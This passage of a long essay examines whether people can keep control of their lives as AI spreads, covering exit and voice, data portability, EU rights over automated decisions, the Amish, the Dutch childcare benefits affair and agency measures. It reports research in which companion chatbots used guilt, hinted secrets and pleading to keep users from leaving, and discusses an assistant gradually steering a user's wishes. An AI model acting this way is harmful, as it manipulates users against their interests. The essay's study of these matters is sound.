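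Suppose 1,000 people in Ana's town use the same assistant she does, and 50 of them know enough to spot its mistakes and write complaints that managers read. If 100 people leave, including 40 of those 50, the company loses 10% of its local customers but 80% of its effective local critics. Ana could end up with a worse assistant than if nobody had been able to leave.

However, managers can also ignore people who have no way out. Hirschman concluded that easy exit makes people less willing to complain but gives their complaints more force. Beard, Macher and Mayo show in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* that competition could therefore, in theory, either raise or lower the number of complaints, but their data on local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) model complaints as part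 of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers, and conclude that customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets. They tested this on tweets to major American airlines. Most of those passengers could still have flown with another airline or stayed at home, so the results are weak evidence about a provider that nobody can leave.

Exit can also strengthen voice when it is sudden and visible, although a steady loss of critics seems to weaken it. In 1993, Hirschman applied his theory to East Germany, where emigration and the expulsion of dissidents had for decades removed people who might have led an opposition. When Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria in 1989, thousands left within weeks, and seeing them go helped prompt those who stayed to protest.

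### What someone needs in order to leave

Someone who can really leave has:

1. somewhere to go that differs in the respect she minds about
2. the means to get there, such as money, documents or skills
3. knowledge that the alternative exists and roughly what it is like
4. a cost she can bear, including what she has to leave behind
5. no punishment for going

A legal right to leave often guarantees only the last of these. Many financially dependent spouses, for example, have the right to divorce but can't afford to. Someone punishes a person for leaving by adding a loss, either to keep her from going or to make an example of her. Losing something by leaving isn't otherwise a punishment. If Ana quits a choir, she loses the singing, but nobody has wronged her.

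### Changing AI assistants

Ana has rival assistants to choose from and can probably afford one. Her main difficulty is that she would leave behind the record her present assistant has built up over several years, including which bills she disputes, which doctor she trusts and what she has told the benefits office. Economists call the expense and trouble of changing supplier a switching cost, and they call it lock-in when that cost keeps people with a supplier they would no longer choose.

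The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has given people a right to data portability since 2018. Under Article 20, Ana can get a machine-readable copy of the data she has provided to a company, and can have it sent directly to a rival where technically feasible. According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, this covers what she typed and what the service recorded about her activity, but not what the company inferred from it. If the assistant has worked out that she abandons any form longer than four pages, the company doesn't have to include that in the copy, even though inferences like this are a large part of what makes an old assistant more useful than a new one.

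Some assistants, including Claude, can write out what they remember about a user for her to paste into a rival. This takes minutes, but the old provider's model writes the summary, and Ana can't easily tell what it left out. She would also have to reconnect her bank, her calendar and her account at the benefits office, each of which might accept only certain assistants. A common format for memories would help her, as would a rule requiring banks and public offices to accept any assistant that meets a security standard.

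Portability can help even people who never switch providers. Until 1993, American businesses could not keep their freephone numbers when they changed telephone companies. V. Brian Viard found in 2007 that AT&T and MCI cut their margins on freephone contracts once customers could take their numbers with them. An AI assistant's memory is harder to move than a telephone number, which works the same way with every company, so the effect might be smaller for assistants.

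A provider can also make leaving unpleasant. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Users quite often say goodbye before they log off. In three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2% and was higher in longer conversations.

The researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side of the conversation. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, a hinted secret or a similar tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, belongs to a public benefit corporation and is meant to support wellbeing. It produced no such replies, so chatbots don't have to behave this way.

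In a May 2025 experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's reply | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a peaceful day (control) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
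| Pretends to grab the person's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the person is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for the person | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of hinting at a secret, while anger made people write more messages but did not keep them in the conversation much longer. In 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% answered politely, as they might have answered a person.

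These participants stayed an extra minute but could still leave, and they had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Someone who had talked to it every night for two years might find leaving much harder, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. Ending a conversation is also easier than closing an account. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may prolong conversations but lose customers. People who objected to the tactics mostly complained to the chatbot, and those complaints count as voice only if somebody at the company reads them.

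### Refusing an automated decision

Ana can't switch to a rival benefits office, so the closest she can come to exit is having a person decide her claim. Two EU laws, the GDPR and the AI Act, are relevant to that option.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those made by software alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on a high-risk AI system's output, with such effects, which the person thinks harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
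| What it grants | A right not to be subject to the decision; under the contract and consent exceptions, a right to human intervention, to give her view and to contest the result | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Main exceptions | The decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented | Systems for critical infrastructure; limits in EU or national law; cases where other EU law already grants the right |
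| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026, though possibly later in practice |

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, but the exceptions may still be too broad to protect Ana. The state that runs the benefits system can also pass a law that lets the benefits office decide by software alone, provided the law includes suitable safeguards.

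Article 22 also covers only decisions that software makes alone. Regulators say human involvement doesn't count if an official approves the software's result without really considering it, but Ana can't see how long the official looked at her file. The EU's Court of Justice closed one gap in 2023 when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

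Article 86 adds most by covering decisions in which a person has the final word. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. But the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 86* gives people no right to refuse or overturn a decision. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may have little practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR's. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, defends the right on the grounds that people can't challenge decisions they don't understand. This is a good reason to have the right, but it means Article 86 supports voice and does not provide exit.

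It isn't certain when people can use this right. A consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an explanation by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponed obligations as those in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading people already have the right. But Chapter III also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a public office could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply, and a court may have to decide.

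Article 22 could also change, though it stays as it is until a new law passes. The European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft of the member states' compromise dropped the idea. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed a position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

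Even a strong legal right to a human decision would be of little use to Ana if no one at the office could still decide a claim. If the software takes a day and a clerk takes ten weeks, she may run out of money before she gets the clerk's decision. The wait also gains her nothing if the clerk just copies the software's result.

### Living without the technology

The Amish, Christian communities totalling about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, have turned down many modern technologies for more than a century while their numbers have grown. Each church district, usually a few dozen households, keeps its own rules and considers how a new device would affect family and community life. Many districts let members ride in cars but not own them, or use a telephone in a shared shed but not at home. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, some families had home telephones before their church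 banned them around 1910, so a community can give up a technology it has started to use.

The Amish can do this largely because they refuse things together. One farmer without a car might lose touch with his friends, but where nobody has a car, people live close enough to visit by horse and buggy. They also own farms and businesses and support their own sick and old. The outside world makes this easier, because the Amish use its hospitals and sell to its customers, and in 1965 Congress exempted those who are self-employed from Social Security.

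A group's freedom to refuse a technology can depend on penalising members who leave. As young adults, Amish people choose whether to be baptised. Baptised members who leave may be shunned, even by close relatives, but people who leave before baptism usually aren't. More than four in five people raised Amish join the church, which could mean they like the life or know little about any other.

Ana belongs to no such community, but a government could keep offline options open to everyone. In June 2023, 94.21% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life. Neuchâtel approved a right to digital integrity in November 2024 with about 91% of the vote. In the canton of Zurich, the Pirate Party proposed a similar right. De Boer writes in *The right to be offline* that supporters argued the move to digital services,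 from banking to transport tickets, disadvantaged children and the elderly. Swissinfo reports that in November 2025, 74.61% of voters rejected the initiative and 55.63% rejected a milder counter-proposal that left out the right to an offline life.

The texts and campaigns differed, so the votes can't show that people in Geneva value life offline more than people in Zurich do. Counters, paper forms and staff also cost money, and most voters may rarely use them. In Ana's town, a right like Geneva's would at least have given residents a legal argument against closing the benefits counter. It would have helped less with her bank, because constitutional rights of this kind mainly bind public bodies.

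### Leaving a community or a state

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick made exit the basis of a political order. He thought people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. Anyone could found a community and give it almost any rules, however strict, as long as its members were free to leave. A minimal state would protect that freedom and stop communities from attacking each other. Under such a system, one community might ban AI while a neighbouring one let AI run everything.

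Competition for members is supposed to keep these communities decent. In Nozick's ideal model, a community will offer a newcomer up to what the others gain from her presence, and if it offers less, another can outbid it. This would protect Ana only as long as other people gain something from having her. If her presence is worth 100 to a community, she can expect offers close to 100, but if AI takes over her work and her presence is then worth only 5, the offers fall to 5, even though she is as free to move as before. People may still want each other as friends, neighbours or fellow believers, so the offers needn't fall to zero, but they might be too low to pay for a house.

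Nozick accepted that in the real world, unlike in his model, moving is expensive, people don't know about every alternative, and communities might keep their members ignorant. Existing states also fall well short of his framework. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to leave any country but no general right to enter another. Many rich countries select immigrants for skills that employers want, so a former payroll clerk may be free to leave but have no country to move to.

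Chandran Kukathas relies on exit even more heavily in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He argues that outsiders should tolerate a group whose rules they find oppressive, as long as it lets its members leave. On his view, a member can have so much to lose that leaving is very hard, and still be free to leave.

Susan Moller Okin objected in a 2002 article on realistic rights of exit that the right to leave a group helps least the people who need it most. Girls in strongly patriarchal groups often get less schooling than boys, marry young, and learn from childhood that a good woman stays. By the time they can legally leave, they may lack the money and skills to do so, and may be unable to imagine another life. Okin also thought that a woman should not have to give up her family and community to escape unfair treatment within them. Women who can't credibly threaten to leave will also have less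 influence if they stay, as Hirschman's theory predicts.

Kukathas worries about who would enforce anything stronger than a right to leave. Someone would have to decide which ways of raising children are acceptable, and a state with that power is usually harder to leave than the group it corrects. Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families for much of the twentieth century, often saying it was for the children's own good. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, at about age 14. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the court should have taken account of what the children wanted.

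Ana at least remembers living without an assistant. Her neighbour's daughter might have one from the age of five that chooses her books, writes her messages and helps settle her quarrels. Nobody would force her to keep it at 18, but she might never have made a plan or repaired a friendship without it. Okin seems to have the better argument here, because if someone has never had the chance to learn the alternative, her staying is poor evidence that she agrees. But Kukathas gives a good reason to keep the remedy modest. Schools could have all children manage without assistants for a few weeks each year, which requires much less power over families than deciding which assistants they may use at home.

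### Refusal that costs too much or changes nothing

Competition can make refusing AI ruinous even when nobody punishes it. A firm that keeps human accountants may go bankrupt if its rivals get the same work done for a tenth of the price. A job applicant who writes her own letters competes with people whose AI assistants send out hundreds. Refusing gets harder as more people use AI, so someone who could easily do without it one year may be unable to a few years later. The Amish avoid some of this pressure because they expect less income and can buy and sell among themselves, but a country with military rivals can't protect itself this way.

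The alternatives may also differ only in name. Suppose Ana can choose among 20 assistants that run on three underlying models. She has 19 alternatives if she dislikes her assistant's voice or price, but if she dislikes how its model handles benefits claims, only assistants that run on the other two models could help, and both models may have the same fault. Hirschman saw that firms with a common fault can exchange their unhappy customers. Each firm loses some and gains about as many from its rivals, so no firm's income falls. The customers keep searching instead of complaining, and he suggested that they might do better with a monopoly, because they would stop looking and start to protest.

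Some effects reach people even after they leave. As Hirschman pointed out, a parent who moves her child to a private school still lives in a society that the public schools have shaped. An Amish farmer who has never touched a computer could still be infected by a virus that someone designed with AI, or harmed in a war that began because two automated defence systems misread each other. The only protections against such effects are laws, treaties and other collective decisions.

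### What a departure costs the provider

Suppose a company earns a profit of *m* from each user and could earn an extra *g* per user through a change that they dislike, such as steering them towards its partners' products. If a share *x* of the users leave, the change still pays as long as:

(1 − x) × (m + g) > m, or x < g / (m + g)

With an *m* of 10 and a *g* of 2, the change is profitable unless more than a sixth of the users leave. Portable memories would raise *x* by making it easier to leave. But *x* has to be net of new arrivals, so it could be close to zero if rivals make the same change and their unhappy users replace those who left.

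The benefits office, by contrast, spends money on Ana instead of earning it, so its budget improves if she emigrates or stops claiming. But if she insists on a human decision, the office has to pay for a clerk's time. To avoid that expense, it might improve the software so that fewer people object, or it might hide the request form. Public statistics on how many people ask for a human decision and how long they wait would make hiding the form harder.

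Changing assistants is the form of exit most likely to discipline a powerful provider, if users can take their records with them and the rival runs on a different model. Joining a community without AI, or emigrating, mostly changes where a person lives and puts little pressure on providers. The absence of 400,000 Amish would hardly affect an AI company with hundreds of millions of users. Moving can still rescue someone from a bad situation, and communities without AI keep alive skills that others might one day need again.

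People who can leave together can also put pressure on the company. If an association represented a fifth of the company's users and could move all their accounts on the same day, the change in the example would cost the company more than it brought in, so the threat of leaving might be enough to prevent it. But the association's members would first have to agree on which changes to oppose, and the company could try to divide them by offering a discount to anyone who stayed.

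## Are these four conditions enough?

Users must agree on what they want before they can threaten to leave together, and none of the four conditions helps them do that. A few test cases suggest that the list has other gaps and includes some things people don't need.

### Six short cases

| Case | What is missing | Does this person run their own life? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rich heir in an autocracy | Any political rights | Mostly, while the ruler leaves her alone | The four conditions don't give people a say in shared decisions |
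| A well-informed prisoner | The ability to leave, and most options | No | Good information can't make up for confinement |
| A monk who owns nothing by choice | Private property | Largely | Secure access to common property can replace ownership |
| A drifter who never plans beyond the week | Long-term plans | Yes, if she could make them | People need the ability to plan but don't have to use it |
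| A client whose financial adviser forges her statements | Information she can check | Only in appearance | Money and plans are worth little if they rest on false figures |
| A person whose assistant has shaped her wishes | None of the four | Doubtful | The four are not enough even for individual agency |

The heir is less secure than she looks. In November 2017 Saudi authorities detained hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in a luxury hotel in Riyadh, and released most of them after they agreed to hand over assets, which the government valued at more than $100 billion in total. Their wealth did not protect them from a ruler whom no court or parliament could restrain.

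The prisoner is a poor test of exit because prison takes away almost everything else too. A better test is someone in a well-run democracy who can't afford to emigrate and whom no other country would admit. She can still direct most of her life, so the ability to leave a state doesn't seem necessary for someone with a real say in how it is run. Having a say can also partly make up for a lack of property. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict forbids monks to own even a pen, but tells the abbot to consult the whole community, including the youngest, before any important decision.

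Until December 2008, thousands of clients of the financier Bernard Madoff could withdraw money and plan their retirements around detailed account statements, but he had invented the trades listed in those statements.

The last case is the hardest. Suppose Ana has savings, a career plan, several good sources and a rival assistant she could switch to. Over two years, her present assistant makes her want a quiet life at home with many paid subscriptions. It tells her only true things, but it chooses which ones to tell her and when. She can check every claim, and she could leave but no longer wants to. The four conditions permit this manipulation, although Raz's condition of independence rules it out and the Claude study counted value judgements that are not a person's own as a form of disempowerment.

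The philosopher John Christman has proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it on learning how it came about. This test works if Ana would be angry to learn what the assistant had done, but it fails if the assistant has also taught her not to mind. The simplest repair to the list is to widen the information condition so that Ana can also find out what her assistant is trying to make her want. This would help only if someone could detect the steering, and Ana is badly placed to do that herself.

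### The power to contest a decision

The power to contest decisions and get them changed, which the heir and the Saudi detainees lacked, could be a fifth condition. Ana has it if she can learn the reasons for a decision, put her case to someone who didn't make it and can change it, and get an answer before the harm is done. This is more than voice in Hirschman's sense, which includes complaints that nobody has to answer, and more than a right of appeal that leads only to an explanation.

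In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that being able to contest what a government does protects people from domination better than having once consented to it. Ana may not need the power to contest what her assistant does if she has money, good information and somewhere else to go, since she can just leave. But she can't just leave a tax authority, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair shows what can happen when people can neither leave nor effectively object.

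### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands has paid parents an allowance towards childcare since 2005. In the early years, the tax authority paid the allowance before checking claims, and the checks sometimes came as long as five years later. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, a parent could have to repay the whole year's allowance because a signature was missing or she had not paid all of her own contribution, even though she had already spent the allowance on childcare. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they were generally asked to repay the most.

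If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan, and the parent had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their cars and homes. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare organisation before investigating them individually. They assumed that about 80% of such a group had done something wrong but had no figures to support this.

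All four conditions failed. The parents' money came from one office, which could stop it and turn past payments into debt. They couldn't plan, because they didn't know whether they would have to repay money they had already spent. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), parents who asked which information was wrong or what evidence was missing often got no answer. They could stop claiming the allowance, but they would still owe the debt.

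Parents couldn't effectively contest the decisions either. The tax authority handled objections slowly, and its reviewers were not independent of the people who had made the first assessment. The highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld full repayment until October 2019, and officials kept enforcing the debts until that November.

The affair suggests that contestation matters separately, even though everything failed at once. A parent could have had savings, a long-term plan and a full copy of her file, and known exactly which contribution she had missed. She would still have owed the whole year's allowance, because the authority had adopted a harsh rule and the court had accepted it. The law didn't clearly require this rule. In 2009 the state's own legal adviser had seen room for smaller, proportionate corrections and had called the strict approach merely "arguable".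 The parent needed someone with the power to overturn the rule. When the court changed its position in 2019, the practice ended within about two months.

The affair is better evidence about administration without exceptions than about AI. A self-learning model selected applications for extra checks using several dozen indicators, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection agency found that the model's use of nationality had been discriminatory. But people chose the rules and stopped the payments, and NL Times quotes testimony to a later inquiry that "they were not automated decisions". In 2004 the government had rejected a hardship clause for extreme cases, in effect because it thought an office making so many payments should work like a machine. Software could apply rules without exceptions to far more people, though it could also help officials distinguish a missing signature from fraud.

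The number of victims is uncertain. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a Dutch government statement, says that about 69,000 people applied for compensation and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to sources of the newspaper NRC, at least 20,000 of those recognised were not victims. Officials had assumed that many parents received no letter before their payments stopped, although records showed that many did. The finance ministry said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, there were still up to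 about 23,000 real victims.

The Venice Commission, a group of legal experts who advise the Council of Europe, called the failures serious and systemic but found that the mechanisms of the rule of law had eventually worked, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021). Parliament did hold an inquiry, the courts changed course, and the whole government resigned in January 2021, as DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports. But the National Ombudsman had been warning about harsh fraud policy since 2010, and a correction in 2019 was of little use to someone who had already lost her home.

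Parliament's second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people, and that the underlying patterns persisted. It recommended easier access to legal aid and a right to personal contact with the government. Either would have helped the parents, although personal contact could have done little for them if the official still had to apply the same rule.

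The legal consequences are still unfolding. On 25 November 2026, the court in The Hague published a judgment that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. In December, three members of parliament asked the government about the judgment in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

Parents could hardly have discovered on their own that a model was using their nationality. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that individuals can't be expected to find bias and errors in complex systems, so they need courts, regulators and ombudsmen to contest decisions effectively. His comments appear in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report on a 2026 survey, *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*. In the case of Ana's manipulated wishes, a regulator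 could compare what the assistant told thousands of users and challenge it on behalf of people who had no complaint.

### The capability approach

Sen and Nussbaum would start from what people can actually do and be, which they call capabilities. In a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, Sen objected to using people's resources to judge how well they fare, because people differ in what they can do with the same amount. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need much more money than her neighbour to get around the same town. The same objection applies to the four conditions, since a full copy of a benefits file gives little control to someone who can't read it.

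Sen also distinguished fasting from starving, since a person who fasts could eat. This distinction explains the monk and the drifter better than the four conditions do. They have given up something they could have had, and the monk could presumably have it again if he left.

Some of Nussbaum's ten central capabilities correspond closely to the four proposed conditions. Practical reason includes planning one's own life, and control over one's environment includes holding property. Others, such as health, play, friendship and living with concern for animals and nature, matter more to a good life than to control over it. Someone in poor health with few friends can still be very much in charge of their life. The four conditions are therefore better suited to the narrower question of agency, but they leave out effective participation in political choices, which Nussbaum includes under control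 over one's environment.

Sen declined to fix a single list because he thought each society should work out its own through public discussion. That seems right for a list meant to protect people's power to decide, but people need some power already to take part in the discussion.

Another kind of list would name a person's abilities. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, at Elon University in the United States, asked experts which capacities people would need as AI takes a larger role. The essays in its chapter *Cultivating Human Agency* put most weight on independent judgement, critical thinking and the "metaskill of learning", though there is no numerical ranking. The survey also asked about eight dimensions of resilience, but the center left those answers out of its report. *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* calls the survey non-scientific because the 386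 respondents were not a random sample. Judgement would have helped some of the Dutch parents notice that something was wrong, but many had already noticed.

### Dependence and domination

Relational accounts of autonomy raise a deeper objection, that independence is the wrong ideal. Jennifer Nedelsky argued in *Reconceiving Autonomy* (1989) that people become autonomous through relationships with parents, teachers and friends, not through isolation. Eva Feder Kittay added in *Love's Labor* (1999) that everyone starts life dependent and many end it that way. Their carers come to depend on others too, because it is hard to earn a living while looking after someone full time. A theory that idealizes independence has little to offer either group and can make needing help look like a failure.

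The best reply is that a person can depend on others without being dominated by them. Polio had paralysed Ed Roberts from the neck down, and he needed help with almost everything. In 1972 he helped found the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley, California. He and other activists used "independence" to mean deciding who helped them, when and how. An institution might have given him the same meals and washing, but the staff would have chosen the hours, and he could not have dismissed a nurse who bullied him.

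Sen discussed a similar example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). A disabled woman might get no help, dependable help from volunteers or a public service, or help from paid staff who must follow her orders. In terms of capability, the big difference is between no help and either kind of help, because with either kind she can go out whenever she likes. For a republican such as Pettit, she is free only with staff she can command, because volunteers could stop coming. Sen thought that both differences matter and neither theory should be reduced to the other. Ana's case supports him, because losing her assistant would leave her worse off in practice, and keeping it only as long as the company allows leaves her insecure.

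Marilyn Friedman objected in 2008 that Pettit's definition makes nearly all care look like domination, since most carers could interfere at will with the people they look after. Kittay's definition avoids this problem. She defines domination as using power against another person's interests and for morally illegitimate purposes, so a good carer doesn't dominate anyone. But the company behind Ana's assistant wouldn't either, as long as it behaved well. Pettit's definition seems better for companies and offices, which can have many outside checks and still be useful. It fits families less well, because closeness brings some power to hurt, and constant supervision would itself do harm.

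Economic independence should therefore mean that the people Ana relies on can't use her need against her at will. And some people will always need others to contest decisions for them, as Kittay has had to do for her daughter, who has severe cognitive disabilities.

### When each person has control but people together don't

Even if everyone met all five conditions, people might still have no collective control. Ana's town lost its benefits counter through separate choices, and economist Alfred Kahn's *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966) describes a similar real case. The railway had been the only reliable way in and out of Ithaca, New York, in bad weather. In good weather most travellers drove or flew, so the passenger trains lost money and the railway withdrew them. Nobody had asked the travellers whether they would together pay to keep the trains, and Kahn thought they might have agreed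 to.

The power to contest one's own case doesn't solve this problem. The Dutch tax authority had stopped payments to parents as a group, but after the Ombudsman reported on 232 families in 2017, it was unwilling to compensate them as a group. They could apply for damages one at a time, so a parent might have won her claim without changing anything for the next parent. The responsible minister treated the case as isolated and did not realise how widespread the problems were until mid-2019.

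Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, define collective self-determination as a society's capacity to form shared judgements about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. They describe how it could decline even if no individual does anything wrong. Suppose an office asks the public to comment on a plan and verifies that every comment comes from a real person. Officials have learned to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows or cares a lot. Once most people use AI to write their letters, all the letters are long and well argued, and officials can no longer tell how strongly anyone feels.

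Some of the conditions can be restated for a whole people more easily than others:

| Condition | For one person | For people together | Threshold or degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | An income that no single body can stop | Public revenue and services that no single AI supplier can cut off | A threshold for refusing an offer; a matter of degree above it |
| Long-term planning | Commitments over years that she can revise | Laws and projects that outlast one government but that a later one can change | Degree |
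| Information one can check | A source her supplier doesn't control | Independent statistics, courts and news that most people can use | Degree overall, but each check must come in time to act |
| The ability to leave | Another assistant, employer or town | Dropping a supplier or withdrawing from a treaty | A threshold, since the cost is either bearable or not |
| The power to contest | Someone independent who can reverse a decision about her | Elections, courts and referendums that can change the rules | A threshold for having any real remedy; speed and cost are matters of degree |

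Exit is the hardest condition to restate. A town can drop its AI supplier, and a country can leave a treaty, but humanity as a whole can't leave a world economy run by AI systems. At that scale, people would have to rely mainly on their power to change decisions. That power depends on having enough people in decisive coalitions, which no individual can arrange alone.

### How the conditions affect each other

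Losing one condition can quickly lead to losing the others. In Universiteit Leiden's *Public Administration student Benito investigated benefits scandal* (2025), a member of the commission that studied the affected Dutch families says sudden debt led to stress, mental health problems, lost jobs and quarrels between partners. NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations* reports the commission's finding that at least 3,532 children were taken from their families. A parent in that position has little money for a lawyer and little energy to gather evidence, and so may be unable to contest a decision just when they most need to.

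The conditions can also conflict with each other. Hirschman saw that when exit is easy, the people who complain most effectively may leave. Many long-term plans need someone to give up some freedom to leave, since a bank won't lend for 25 years to a borrower who can walk away from the debt. The power to contest decisions can make planning harder, because nobody can rely on a decision that others may reopen at any time. Most legal systems therefore set deadlines for appeals. The Dutch rules on childcare allowance got this balance badly wrong, since the authority could reopen a parent's claim years later, but the parent had little chance of getting the authority's decision changed.

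Thorough review also takes time. In March 2026, about 9,000 parents were waiting for a Dutch committee to assess their actual losses individually. The government expected the assessments to take another 15 years, so it asked parents to use quicker procedures based on standard amounts. Most parents would probably be better off with a rough estimate within a year or two than an exact one in 2041, provided they can still challenge it if it is badly wrong.

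Because the conditions depend on each other, a high average can hide a serious gap. Suppose Ana scored 0.9 out of 1 on each of the four original conditions but only 0.1 on her power to contest. Her average would be a fairly good 0.74. The United Nations faced a similar problem with its Human Development Index, which draws on Sen's work, and in 2010 it switched to the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. The geometric mean would give Ana 0.58. Even that may be too generous if the benefits office makes a serious mistake, because then almost everything depends on her power to contest it.

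## Can AI systems be designed to leave people in charge?

Because Ana's assistant handles so much of her life, designing it better could strengthen several of these conditions at once. Researchers call a system intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user intends, rather than pursuing its own aims or its maker's. An early paper argued that someone like Ana could lose control of her life even to an intent-aligned system.

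### Getting what one asks for

The argument of Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, starts from where intentions come from:

1. People's goals and values come partly from biology and partly from their surroundings.
2. An AI system that people consult all day is part of those surroundings, so it influences the intentions it serves.
3. Feeling in control is separate from being in control, so people may not notice this influence.
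4. A system that serves many goals at once will favour the ones that are easiest to satisfy, and the others will gradually matter less.
5. People's options therefore shrink over time, unless the system treats their agency as something to protect separately.

The AI system doesn't seek power or misunderstand anyone at any step. *Gradual Disempowerment* made a similar claim about institutions two years later, but here a person can lose agency while using a single assistant.

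A simulation illustrates steps 4 and 5. Simulated people chose repeatedly among four actions that were equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each action drifted at random, and an AI system raised the value of whichever action it recommended by 1/200 the size of the random changes. After 10,000 steps, the people had settled on a single action. They also earned much more reward than they did without the AI system, so it had served them well by their own standards.

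A push that small can overcome random changes because they mostly cancel out. Ten thousand random changes of one unit each will typically leave a value about 100 units from where it started, while 10,000 nudges of 1/200 of a unit in one direction add 50. Each nudge also made the recommended action better, which gave the system more reason to recommend it again. But the result largely follows from the assumption that these people never get bored or want variety. It shows that slight, consistent steering can narrow a person's choices, but not that real assistants steer this way.

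One reader of Mitelut's summary objected that people value having options, so an AI system that had learned human values would preserve those options. Mitelut replied that human values are flexible, and that agency needs separate protection because optimisation would otherwise gradually reduce it. The reader seems right about a system that serves what people would want on reflection, but not about an assistant that serves what Ana asks for today, because she rarely asks it to keep her options open.

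Mitelut and colleagues draw a more doubtful conclusion from step 2. They argue that if AI systems can shape people's judgements, people's feedback is a poor test of whether those systems are safe. They therefore want AI systems themselves to assess the effects on human agency. This would protect people's control by having AI systems, rather than people, decide whether people still have it.

The evidence since 2023 supports parts of the argument. The study of Claude conversations found people sending messages they later disowned, but no confirmed case of someone adopting values that were not their own, which is the change the argument most depends on. Researchers have made more progress in measuring human agency and training AI systems to increase it.

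### Counting reachable futures

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the best-known measure, empowerment, in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry into their future states:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

*A* is the person's action or sequence of actions, and *S′* is the state that follows. *I*, the mutual information, is the number of bits that seeing the state would reveal about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose her actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013) that the measure therefore concerns potential influence. A person's ability to open a door counts even if she doesn't open it.

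In a perfectly predictable world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof. If the person picks one action sequence for each reachable state and uses them all equally often, the resulting state shows which sequence she used.

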